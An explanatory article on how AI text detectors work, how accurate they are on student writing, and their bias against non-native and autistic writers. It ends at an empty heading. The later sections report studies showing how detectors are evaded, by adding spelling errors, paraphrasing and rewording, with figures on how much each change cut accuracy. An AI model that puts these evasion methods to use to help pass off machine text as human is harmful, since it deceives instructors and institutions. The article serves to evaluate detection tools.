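# How accurate AI text detectors are on student writing, and why rewording defeats them

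## How a detector reaches a verdict and how its errors are counted

An AI text detector estimates, from the wording of a text alone, whether a language model wrote it. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write by repeating that step. Schools and universities have run detectors on student work since 2023, mainly to look for undisclosed AI use. A detector can flag an essay that a student wrote entirely on their own, or pass one that came straight from a chatbot. Most of the dispute over detectors is about how often each error happens, on whose writing, and how much rewording it takes for a flagged text to pass.

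AI detectors often appear on the same screen as universities' older plagiarism checkers, but the two do different jobs. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) explains that a plagiarism checker such as Turnitin compares a submission with a large database of web pages, academic publications and earlier student papers, and reports the overlap. It works only if the copied text is in the database. An instructor can then open the source and compare the two passages. A chatbot usually composes new text with no close match anywhere, so there is no source to find. A detector relies only on statistical patterns in the wording, and the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, points out that nobody can verify its finding independently of those statistics.

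### Measuring predictability

One family of detectors uses a ready-made language model as a measuring instrument. This scoring model need not be the one that wrote the text. It goes through the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the detector records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a text of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L,

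perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(−1/L)

Take four words to which the scoring model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/128, and the fourth root of 128 is about 3.4. Four other words, with probabilities of 1/8, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/32, have a product of 1/16,384 and a perplexity of about 11.3. On average the model was as uncertain about the first text as if it faced 3.4 equally likely words at each step, and about the second as if it faced 11.3. A detector with its cut-off anywhere between those values would call the first text machine-written and the second human. (Real detectors need far more than four words.)

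The reasoning is that language models tend to produce words that language models rate as likely, while people do so less consistently. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) adds that training a model consists of lowering this same score, so machine text is expected to score low.

Burstiness, a companion measure, is how much sentence length or predictability varies across a text. A person may follow a thirty-word sentence with a four-word one, or a predictable sentence with a surprising one, while a chatbot's sentences often vary less. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) built a detector from more than 60 features of style. Its two most useful features were the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence and the density of stock AI phrases.

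Perplexity is a flawed signal because it depends on what a text is about as well as on who wrote it. A famous document in the scoring model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence, looks highly predictable although people wrote it. Machine text can just as easily look human. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the passage had a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text. "Capybara" and "astrophysics" are an unlikely pair when the text is scored without the prompt.

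Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two closely related models. The first measures the text's log-perplexity, the logarithm of the number above. The detector then works out how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first at every point in the same text, a quantity they call cross-perplexity. This gives a baseline for how surprising any machine's continuation would be in that context. The Binoculars score is the ratio

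B = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

and a low score points to a machine. The ratio can reverse a verdict based on perplexity alone. In logarithms to base 2, the two four-word texts score 1.75 and 3.5. Suppose the baseline is 1.75 for the first and 4.5 for the second. The ratios are then 1.0 and about 0.78, and with the paper's cut-off of 0.901 the more surprising text is the one that counts as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73, and Binoculars classified it correctly.

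### Training a classifier on labelled text

The main alternative is to train a neural network on examples. The builders collect texts whose origin they know, label each one human or AI, and adjust the network until its outputs match the labels, without specifying which features of wording should count.

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the researchers' company, Pangram Labs, trained its detector. They started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier and so unlikely to include chatbot text. For some of these, they had language models write a "synthetic mirror", an AI text closely matched in content, and they trained a first classifier on the pairs. Most pairs were so easy to tell apart that the classifier soon stopped improving. They then ran this half-trained classifier over the large human pool, had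 models write mirrors of the human documents it wrongly flagged, and trained it again with these pairs added. This procedure, called hard negative mining, concentrates training on the human writing most likely to be mistaken for AI text. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also weighted and calibrated a later version to make a false alarm five times less likely than a miss.

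Originality.ai is also a classifier trained on a large labelled corpus, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in their June 2026 versions. Descriptions of GPTZero differ. Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity and burstiness, and Hans and colleagues listed its 2023 version among the perplexity detectors. The company now says it uses end-to-end deep learning on web, educational and AI-generated text, and its technical paper, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), also presents a neural architecture. The company's description is probably the better guide to the present product.

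Hao sees a trade-off between the designs. People can inspect features such as perplexity, and detectors built on them tend to carry over better to new essay questions and genres. A classifier trained directly on raw text is usually slightly more accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, but people can't see how it reaches a verdict, and its accuracy may fall sharply on unfamiliar material.

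A shortcut is to ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-written, which Hao calls highly unreliable. That warning now looks outdated for the strongest models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a November study, found that frontier chat models used this way rarely mistook a fully human document for AI.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Each of these methods produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold beyond which a text counts as AI-written. A looser threshold catches more AI-written text but also flags more human-written text. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as AI. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. The detection rate, also called recall, is one minus the FNR.

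A single accuracy figure blends the two and can hide either. Imagine 10,000 essays, of which students wrote 9,900 and a chatbot wrote 100, and three detectors that each make 100 mistakes:

| Detector | Human essays flagged | AI essays missed | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 0% | 99% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 99% |

Detector A never flags anything. It is useless, and it is 99% accurate. (Even the two error rates together do not give the share of flagged students who are innocent, since that also depends on how many students used AI.)

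Real detectors can be almost as lopsided. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human scientific abstracts, an FPR of 0.02%. But it labeled 26.5% to 45.2% of the abstracts that a language model had rewritten as fully human, depending on the field. Pangram would therefore suit a journal that wanted to avoid false accusations, but the journal would badly underestimate how much AI text it was receiving.

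Because a maker can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, a fair comparison fixes one of them. Emi and Spero set detectors to a 1% FPR where they could and compared detection rates. But a threshold that gives 1% on one collection of human writing may not give 1% on another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set thresholds to give a 1% FPR on benchmark human text, then ran the detectors on control web pages. An openly available Pangram model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Some of those pages may have contained machine text, so the true FPRs may be somewhat lower, but the gap between the two groups is hard to dismiss. A school has the same problem when a maker calibrates a detector on essays unlike those the school's students write.

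AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two AI texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two human texts score 0.7 and 0.2, the AI text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The perplexity detectors that Baidya and colleagues tested reached about 0.91. Their fine-tuned classifiers reached at least 0.994 on text like their training data, but all of these classifiers did worse on text from other sources.

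AUROC is more useful to researchers comparing methods than to a misconduct office, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no university would tolerate. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC was often unrelated to the detection rate when they held the FPR below 1%, the range that matters when a flag may lead to an accusation.

### What the number on the screen means

For several detectors, a score of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that the student used AI, although that is the natural way to read it.

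Turnitin's percentage is the share of qualifying sentences, meaning ordinary prose in paragraphs, that the detector identifies as likely AI-generated, according to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*. This includes AI text that a paraphrasing tool has since altered. Pangram's score runs from 0 to 1 and expresses the degree of AI involvement. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) classes text as human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted from there to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted from 0.5 to 0.75, and AI at 0.75 or more. Pangram would therefore label a score of 0.80 "AI", while 80% fell under a likely mix of human and AI text in the GPTZero bands listed in *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (2025).

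GPTZero estimates how probable it is that a document is human-written, AI-written or mixed, picks the most probable category, and attaches a level of confidence to the choice, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). In their study of nearly 7,500 applications to a master's programme, Isley, Gaebler and Goel counted only "AI written" verdicts with high confidence. Under that rule, GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT.

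A "Mixed" verdict means that the detector judges a document to be part human and part AI. To reach its verdict, Pangram splits a long text into windows and scores each one. A sample result in *Inference API*, Pangram's documentation for programmers, classifies 70% of the text as AI, 20% as AI-assisted and 10% as human. The short verdict is "Mixed", but the headline above it is "AI Detected", so an instructor who reads only the headline could think a partly human essay was written entirely by AI. Testers must also decide how to count "Mixed" results. Epoch AI used no mixed passages, so it counted "Mixed" as a miss on AI text and would have counted it as a false positive on human text. A tester who counts every "Mixed" as a flag can report a higher detection rate from the same data, at the risk of more false positives.

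The score is only a rough estimate of the share of a text that AI wrote. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) covers a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin. It flagged none of the fully human essays. The score was often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low when AI had written 70% or more. The sample is small and artificial, as a Turnitin executive said in reply, but the results give little reason to treat scores of 35% and 45% as meaningfully different.

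### From the GPT-2 detector to the tools of 2026

Detectors are older than ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI released a classifier for the output of GPT-2, an early language model. It built the classifier by fine-tuning an existing text-analysis network called RoBERTa. Few teachers had reason to notice detectors until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Edward Tian, then a Princeton undergraduate, launched GPTZero in January 2023, and OpenAI followed with a new classifier on 31 January.

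OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that, on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the classifier detected 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI warned against using it on texts under 1,000 characters or as the main basis for a decision, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy. One early classifier's low accuracy does not prove that detection cannot work, though people still cite it as proof.

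In April 2023, Turnitin added a detector to software that universities already owned. By July, almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had enabled it, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). It is still widely used, and Local News Matters found that California State University paid an extra $163,000 for the feature in 2025. There is less evidence about the wider market. GradPilot's *AI Detectors Colleges Actually Use*, a company blog drawing on procurement records from 66 universities up to September 2025, names Turnitin, Copyleaks and GPTZero as the main choices. Other universities, such as Kentucky, have no institutional licence for a detector.

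Turnitin says it aims for a false positive rate under 1%. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), the company limited this claim in May 2023 to documents with more than 20% AI writing and cited a check on 800,000 samples from before GPT. Turnitin's own testing had found more false positives at low scores, so since July 2024 its reports have shown an asterisk, with no number or highlighted passages, for any result above zero and below 20%. The company accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result.

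Turnitin's competitors now report much lower rates. GPTZero puts the FPR of its version 5.0 below 0.03%, with a detection rate above 99% on several of the newest models. Pangram reports an FPR of 0.0041% and a detection rate of 99.66% for Pangram 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. If a university checked 50,000 honest essays a year, the companies' stated rates would mean up to 500 false flags from Turnitin, fewer than 15 from GPTZero, and about two from Pangram.

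These figures come from the detectors' makers, who chose the text they tested on, and the error rate depends on the kind of text. Masrour and colleagues give Pangram 3.3 an FPR of 0.02% on English academic writing and 0.49% on poetry, about 25 times as high. Outside testing partly supports the company's figures. In the November 2026 study of frontier models, Pangram 4.1 had an FPR of 0.00% and detected 96.7% of fully AI documents, a high detection rate but lower than the company reports for Pangram 4.

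Turnitin tells instructors not to use its score as the sole basis for action against a student, and UW-Superior's staff guide, *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, calls the score inconclusive. But Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that many institutions treat these scores as evidence in misconduct procedures, and that some have set thresholds above which disciplinary action may follow.

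## The 2023 Stanford test on essays by non-native English writers

The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some groups of students more than others is a small Stanford University test from March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, a standard test of English as a foreign language. The essays came from a Chinese test-preparation forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. For comparison, the researchers used 88 essays by US eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14.

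The seven detectors came from Originality.ai, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and OpenAI, whose detector was its 2019 classifier for GPT-2 text. On average they flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American eighth-graders' essays as AI-written. Those figures come from the preprint. The version in the journal *Patterns* gives the first as 61.3%, which is the number people usually quote. Across all seven detectors, about 390 of the 637 results for the 91 TOEFL essays were wrong, compared with about 32 of 616 for the eighth-graders' essays.

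All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. Using several detectors is therefore not a reliable safeguard, though some teachers try it. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described a high school teacher who ran every student essay through five. A teacher who acted on any single flag from the seven in this test would have suspected all but two of the writers, and one who waited for all seven to agree would still have suspected about a fifth of them.

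### Why a limited vocabulary looked machine-written

The researchers attributed the false positives to the essays' low perplexity, which means that a scoring model could easily predict each next word. People writing in a second language tend to use fewer different words and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of a machine will therefore flag it. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

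To test the idea, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the vocabulary of both sets of essays. When it gave the TOEFL essays richer, native-like vocabulary, their perplexity rose and the average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. Only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When it simplified the eighth-graders' word choice, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

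Emi (2025), writing on behalf of a rival detector in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that the researchers still counted essays as human after a chatbot had edited them. This weakens the simplification result more, since some of the new flags may have been correct detections of ChatGPT's wording. It hardly affects the enrichment result, because the detectors flagged far fewer of those essays after ChatGPT had edited them.

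The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than the vocabulary experiments. The writers differed in age, schooling and task as well as first language, and test-preparation essays may be formulaic whoever writes them. The researchers also looked for the same pattern in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based outside English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' ratings. The statistical evidence was modest (p-values of about 0.03), and this analysis covered only perplexity, not detector results.

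### How the same weakness let AI text through

The paper's second finding, which received less attention, was that rewording AI text makes it harder to detect. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, and the most successful detectors caught every one. After ChatGPT revised the essays in a more literary style, the best detector caught 13% of them and the seven detectors averaged 3%, according to The Hechinger Report. When ChatGPT revised 145 scientific abstracts into more technical language, the best detection rate fell from 68% to 28%. Perplexity rose sharply in both cases.

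Both errors came from the same flaw. A detector that treats predictable wording as a sign of AI will flag essays by careful learners of English and pass chatbot text with fancier words. The researchers pointed out that, perversely, an honest second-language writer could lower the risk of a false accusation by having an AI tool polish the essay, which might itself break the rules.

Jill Barshay, who wrote the Hechinger story, repeated the exercise with a paragraph about plagiarism. Several detectors flagged the plain version and none flagged the ornate one, but Barshay thought the ornate one was so overblown that a teacher would have been suspicious at once.

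### The companies' replies

Turnitin's detector was not one of the seven tested. In The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said that the company had trained the detector on writing by multilingual students, among others, and that it should not have the bias. But Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* says the university switched the feature off on 13 September 2023, after several months of use, partly because false positives were especially common among students whose first language was not English.

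Turnitin published figures the following month. Adamson, in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, objected that the 91 TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, too short for Turnitin to score, and suggested this was perhaps why the researchers had left the product out. A simpler reason is that they ran their test in March and Turnitin released its detector in April. Adamson then tested up to 2,000 texts each from second-language and native writers. For texts of at least 300 words, the difference in false positive rates between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was wider, and the false positive rate was significantly above the company's 1% target.

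Turnitin concedes more in that reply than the title suggests. It found a gap on short texts, and avoids this problem by not scoring anything under 300 words. With groups of about 2,000 and error rates near 1%, the test could also have missed a real half-percentage-point difference. Most of the second-language texts were short school-level tasks, because Turnitin had no comparable collection of full-length university work.

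Pangram and GPTZero have since run their own detectors on the collections of learner writing that Turnitin used. Emi gives the rates for Turnitin and Pangram, and GPTZero reports its own. All are for texts of 300 words or more:

| Detector | Date of report | FPR, second-language writers | FPR, native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | October 2023 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram | April 2025 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
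| GPTZero 5.0 | November 2026 | 0 of 5,527 texts | 0 of 4,097 texts |

Both newer detectors also cleared all 91 of the original TOEFL essays. This is limited evidence of their accuracy, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays would still have about a 40% chance of clearing all 91. The essays have also been public since 2023, so a company could have trained on them. Pangram says it kept them out of its training data. GPTZero says this only about the test portion of PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of US school essays. Its detector flagged none of those 10,402 essays, including 914 by English learners, which is stronger evidence than its result on the TOEFL essays.

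In its largest test, Pangram flagged eight of 25,021 learner texts, or 0.032%. Emi describes this as not significantly higher than the company's general rate of 0.01%. But at that rate Pangram would have falsely flagged two or three, and chance doesn't easily explain eight. There may still be a gap of about two texts in 10,000 between the groups.

### What outside researchers have found since

Other researchers report worse results, though mostly for other products. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the Stanford essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. No university could defend that rate, though it is far below 61% and lower than the 48% flagged by the best of the seven detectors in 2023.

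Using a newer scoring model, Al Ali and colleagues confirmed that the TOEFL essays were more predictable than the American ones. But Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with predictability, so something else about the essays must have triggered the flags. In Czech, the main subject of the study, learners' essays were less predictable than those of native pupils. Grammatical errors make a text harder to predict, and in Czech, which has many word endings, they probably outweighed the effect of a small vocabulary. None of the three kinds of detector tested in the study was consistently biased against learners of Czech.

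Group comparisons like this can't show whether language or something else made the difference. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by running 13 research detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, both before and after native-speaking professional editors corrected them. The author and content were therefore the same in both versions. On unedited manuscripts from before 2023, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that uses a simple measure of word predictability.

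Editing by native speakers reduced false flags for some detectors but not all, so non-native phrasing was probably not the main trigger. The false-flag rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a trained classifier, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's probabilities. The detectors that flagged nearly everything before the editing still did so afterward, which suggests that their thresholds were wrong for academic prose. Park and colleagues tested no commercial products, and their results are best read as a warning about using free research code on students.

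Wider comparisons have also found this bias. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 systems and found that they more often labelled essays by English learners as machine-written, according to the summary in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026). That 2026 paper, which studies Russian texts, adds that researchers usually compare groups of writers and neglect the conditions in which they wrote. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review concerned with medical students, gives median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experimental studies. Because those studies tested different detectors, the medians are not the error rates of any one product.

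The 61% figure is now mostly out of date. It describes seven detectors as they stood on 15 March 2023, most of them built on GPT-2, and at least two of the makers, OpenAI and Quill.org, withdrew detectors that summer. Liang and colleagues warned that their samples were small and that detectors built on newer models might behave differently. Current evidence for GPTZero and Pangram shows that the gap on longer essays has almost disappeared, but the companies produced that evidence themselves. An outside test of Plagramme found a large gap on short essays. Many universities use Turnitin, but the figures its rivals quote for it are three years old.

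Commentators often skip these distinctions. In 2026 the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, published two blog posts that rest largely on the Stanford result. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) says that the tools universities use are more likely to flag international students than any other group. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), whose author runs an education technology company, is more careful about how much error rates vary, but still says that they are worst for students who learned English later. These claims are well supported for the detectors of early 2023, but applying them to the leading products of late 2026 requires newer evidence than either post offers.

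Universities can't use a company's test to dismiss the question, either. Aformeziem describes a case in which the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales partly upheld a student's complaint. The ombudsman found, among other things, that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

### Autistic writers

In another of the ombudsman's cases, a university penalised a student with autism over an AI accusation, then cleared them on reconsideration. The same detection software had already flagged an earlier piece of the student's work that turned out to be entirely human-written. Autistic students and academics have described similar experiences since 2023, often suggesting that a formal or repetitive style was the cause.

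Chambers and Kelley (2025), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether a detector flags autistic people's writing more often. They used about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with a similar style. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because it flagged short posts more often, and posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 posts, each cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjustment for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

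The detector, one of the seven in the Stanford test, was OpenAI's 2019 classifier for recognising text from GPT-2, a model that no student would now use. Its error rate also depends heavily on the kind of text. A RoBERTa detector from the same OpenAI research flagged 93.1% of the unedited academic manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested, so the rates below 2% on Reddit are weak evidence of how it would perform on coursework.

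The researchers also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. The general group will have included some autistic people, and the autism-forum group some relatives, which would tend to hide a difference. Some posts were recent enough for AI to have written them, which could have distorted the gap in either direction. Perplexity does not seem to explain the gap, since it was about the same in both groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the autism-forum posts.

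The closest figure for current commercial detectors comes from GPTZero, whose version 5.0 flagged none of 1,172 essays by US school students with disabilities. The company does not report results for autistic students separately, so the figure does not show whether the detector performs differently on their essays.

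## The 2023 test of six kinds of rewording against seven detectors

The Stanford researchers reworded AI text mainly by changing its vocabulary, and they ran their test before Turnitin released its detector. In September and October 2023, Perkins, Roe and colleagues from British University Vietnam and James Cook University Singapore tested a wider range of changes and included Turnitin. For *Simple techniques to bypass GenAI text detectors* (2024), they took texts by three chatbots, altered each one in six ways and ran every version through seven detectors. The changes lowered the detectors' average accuracy on AI text from 39.5% to about 22%. Both figures depend on an unusual way of scoring and on which chatbot wrote the text.

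### The texts and the changes

The researchers started with 15 texts, five each from OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini). Each model wrote a short university essay, a professional blog post, a cover letter for an internship, a comparison at middle-school level and a magazine article. The researchers asked for about 500 words each time because some detectors limited text length.

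For five of the six changes, the chatbot that wrote each text also rewrote it. It added spelling errors, varied the sentence length more (to raise burstiness), made the language more complex, made it simpler, or imitated a competent but imperfect second-language writer. For the sixth change, the researchers used an automated paraphrasing tool. Nobody edited any text by hand. Six versions of each of the 15 texts would have made 90, but one was unusable, which left 89.

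Members of the team wrote ten more texts as human controls. Some writers were academic staff whose main language was English, and others were Vietnamese undergraduates with English as a second language.

Four of the seven detectors had also been in the Stanford test: GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Crossplag and OpenAI's 2019 classifier for GPT-2 text. The other three were Turnitin, Copyleaks and GPTKit. The researchers report 805 tests, of which 797 were valid. Running 114 texts through seven detectors would make 798 tests, so the 805 seems to include the text that nobody managed to produce.

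### How the researchers calculated accuracy

Some of these detectors gave a percentage and others a phrase such as "likely to be written entirely by AI". To compare them, Perkins and colleagues sorted every result into five steps. They adapted a method that Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, had devised for a test of 14 tools earlier that year. They then calculated accuracy in three ways and took the mean. For an AI-written text, the credit works like this:

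| Detector's AI score | Label | Binary credit | Semi-binary credit | Logarithmic credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | True positive | 1 | 1 | 16/16 |
| 60–80% | Partially true positive | 0 | 0.5 | 8/16 |
| 40–60% | Unclear | 0 | 0 | 4/16 |
| 20–40% | Partially false negative | 0 | 0 | 2/16 |
| 0–20% | False negative | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |

For human-written text the scale runs the other way, so a score near zero earns full credit.

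Suppose a detector gives five AI texts scores of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Its binary accuracy is 1 out of 5, or 20%. Its semi-binary accuracy is 1.5 out of 5, or 30%. Its logarithmic accuracy is 31/16 out of 5, or about 39%. The mean of the three is just under 30%. A teacher who flagged every text scoring above 60% would catch two of the five, or 40%.

The averaged accuracy can therefore be much lower than the detection rate. Its minimum is about 2%, because a detector that confidently labels every AI text as human still receives a sixteenth of the logarithmic credit.

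The scale fits some products badly because it treats every percentage as a degree of confidence. Turnitin's percentage is the share of an essay's sentences that it attributes to AI. If that share was half, the researchers recorded the result as unclear and gave it almost no credit, though many instructors would regard the same report as a serious finding.

GPTZero's middle verdict is that a text "may include parts written by AI". Weber-Wulff and colleagues had counted this verdict as partly correct on AI text and as a false accusation on human text, while Perkins and colleagues counted it as unclear on both. GPTZero's results in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even though the method is nominally the same.

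### How far each detector fell

The figures below show average accuracy on AI text and how many human-written controls each detector wrongly scored as 60% AI or more.

| Detector | Unaltered AI text | Reworded AI text | Fall, in points | Human texts flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.2 | 5 |
| Crossplag | 54.3% | 32.4% | 21.9 | 3 |
| Turnitin | 50.0% | 7.9% | 42.1 | 0 |
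| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | 34.7% | 17.5% | 17.2 | 0 |
| ZeroGPT | 31.3% | 17.3% | 14.0 | 0 |
| GPTZero | 26.4% | 16.7% | 9.7 | 1 |
| GPTKit | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 39.5% | 22.1% | 17.4 | 1.3 |

The figure people usually quote from this study, 17.4%, is the fall in accuracy in percentage points, not the accuracy that remained. The abstract of the team's preprint, *GenAI Detection Tools, Adversarial Techniques and Implications for Inclusivity in Higher Education* (2024), is easy to misread because it gives 39.5% as the accuracy rate and then puts 17.4% in brackets after the words "major reductions in accuracy". The Decoder's *Study cautions against use of AI text detection tools in higher education* reported a drop from 39.5% to 17.4%, but the figures for individual detectors further down the same article average 22%, which matches a fall of 17.4 points.

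Turnitin's accuracy fell the most. It ranked third of the seven detectors on the original AI texts but sixth on the reworded ones, where its 7.9% was not far above the lowest possible result. Across both sets, it gave 88 of the 104 AI texts a score below 40%. It also flagged none of the human controls, which fits the company's stated willingness to miss some AI writing to avoid false accusations.

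Copyleaks scored highest on reworded AI text, at 58.7%, but it also wrongly flagged half of the human controls. If it flagged half of all human writing, that score would be little better than guessing. GPTKit's score fell only 1.5 points after rewording, but it was already very low, so the small drop doesn't show that GPTKit is robust.

Some accounts may give higher starting figures, such as 61% for Turnitin and 64.8% for Copyleaks. These come from the same paper, where the researchers describe the Copyleaks figure as the share of AI texts it detected. But both figures pool the 15 AI texts with the ten human ones, which raises the score of any detector that labels most texts human. GPTKit's score, for example, rises from 6% to 37.3% when the human texts are included.

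### The chatbot mattered more than the averages suggest

Before any rewording, the seven detectors averaged 76.9% on Bard's texts, 23.9% on GPT-4's and 17.7% on Claude 2's. After it, they averaged about 38% on Bard's, 18% on GPT-4's and 10% on Claude 2's. Bard's texts account for roughly three quarters of the overall fall in points, mostly because they had so much further to fall. In relative terms Claude 2's texts lost nearly as much, a little under half of their starting accuracy. (The paper gives the average fall for GPT-4 as 7.6 points, but the six results listed for it average 5.9.)

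The detectors of autumn 2023 already missed most of what GPT-4 and Claude 2 wrote, even when nobody had tried to disguise it, and rewording made them miss more. Bard was the only model whose text they detected fairly well before rewording and poorly afterward.

Two of the changes made GPT-4's texts easier to detect, by 5 and 11 points. The test used five texts per chatbot, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

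### Which changes had the most effect

The researchers ranked the six changes by how accurate the detectors remained after each one. They also published separate results for each chatbot. Averaging those results should reproduce the ranking, but it does so for only two of the six changes.

| Change | Accuracy left, published ranking | Accuracy left, averaged from the results by chatbot |
|---|---|---|
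| Added spelling errors | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| More varied sentence length | 15.9% | 27.7% |
| Automated paraphrase | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Simpler language | 21.0% | 35.6% |
| Imitation of a second-language writer | 27.7% | 15.9% |
| More complex language | 37.0% | 21.1% |

The two columns contain nearly the same six numbers, but four of them are matched to different changes. The most likely cause is that one of the paper's tables lists four labels in reverse order. The possible error appears in both the preprint and the published version.

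The difference between the published ranking and the results by chatbot matters most for complexity. In the published ranking, making the language more complex was the least effective change. It lowered the detectors' accuracy by only about 2 points, and the researchers concluded that dense and complex text is not enough on its own to escape detection. In the results by chatbot, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points, and simplifying the language was the least effective change. The Stanford results on technical and simplified wording fit the results by chatbot better. Those results also show an accuracy of just 2.1% on GPT-4's more complex texts, which means that practically every detector confidently called practically every one of them human.

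The two sets of figures disagree about the middle of the ranking, and the paper doesn't show which set is correct, so that part of the ranking isn't reliable enough to use. The results for spelling errors and automated paraphrase are more reliable because both sets agree on them.

Adding spelling errors had the largest effect, but it produced text that hardly any student would hand in. The altered versions generally contained at least 20 errors in about 500 words, even after the researchers asked the chatbots for fewer. Claude 2 and Bard produced some of the worst. Perkins and colleagues still tested these versions, but acknowledged that they would have earned poor marks. The result shows that the detectors were sensitive to surface errors, but a marker would probably have noticed something wrong before running the software.

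Other changes had milder drawbacks. More complex versions often used too much jargon or drifted from the expected style, which could make a marker suspicious. Varying the sentence length often made a text sound more human, though some sentences came out too short for formal writing. The result for automated paraphrase is probably the most useful to a university, because paraphrasing cut detector accuracy by 21 points, more than half of the starting figure, and takes a student almost no effort.

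### Errors on the human texts

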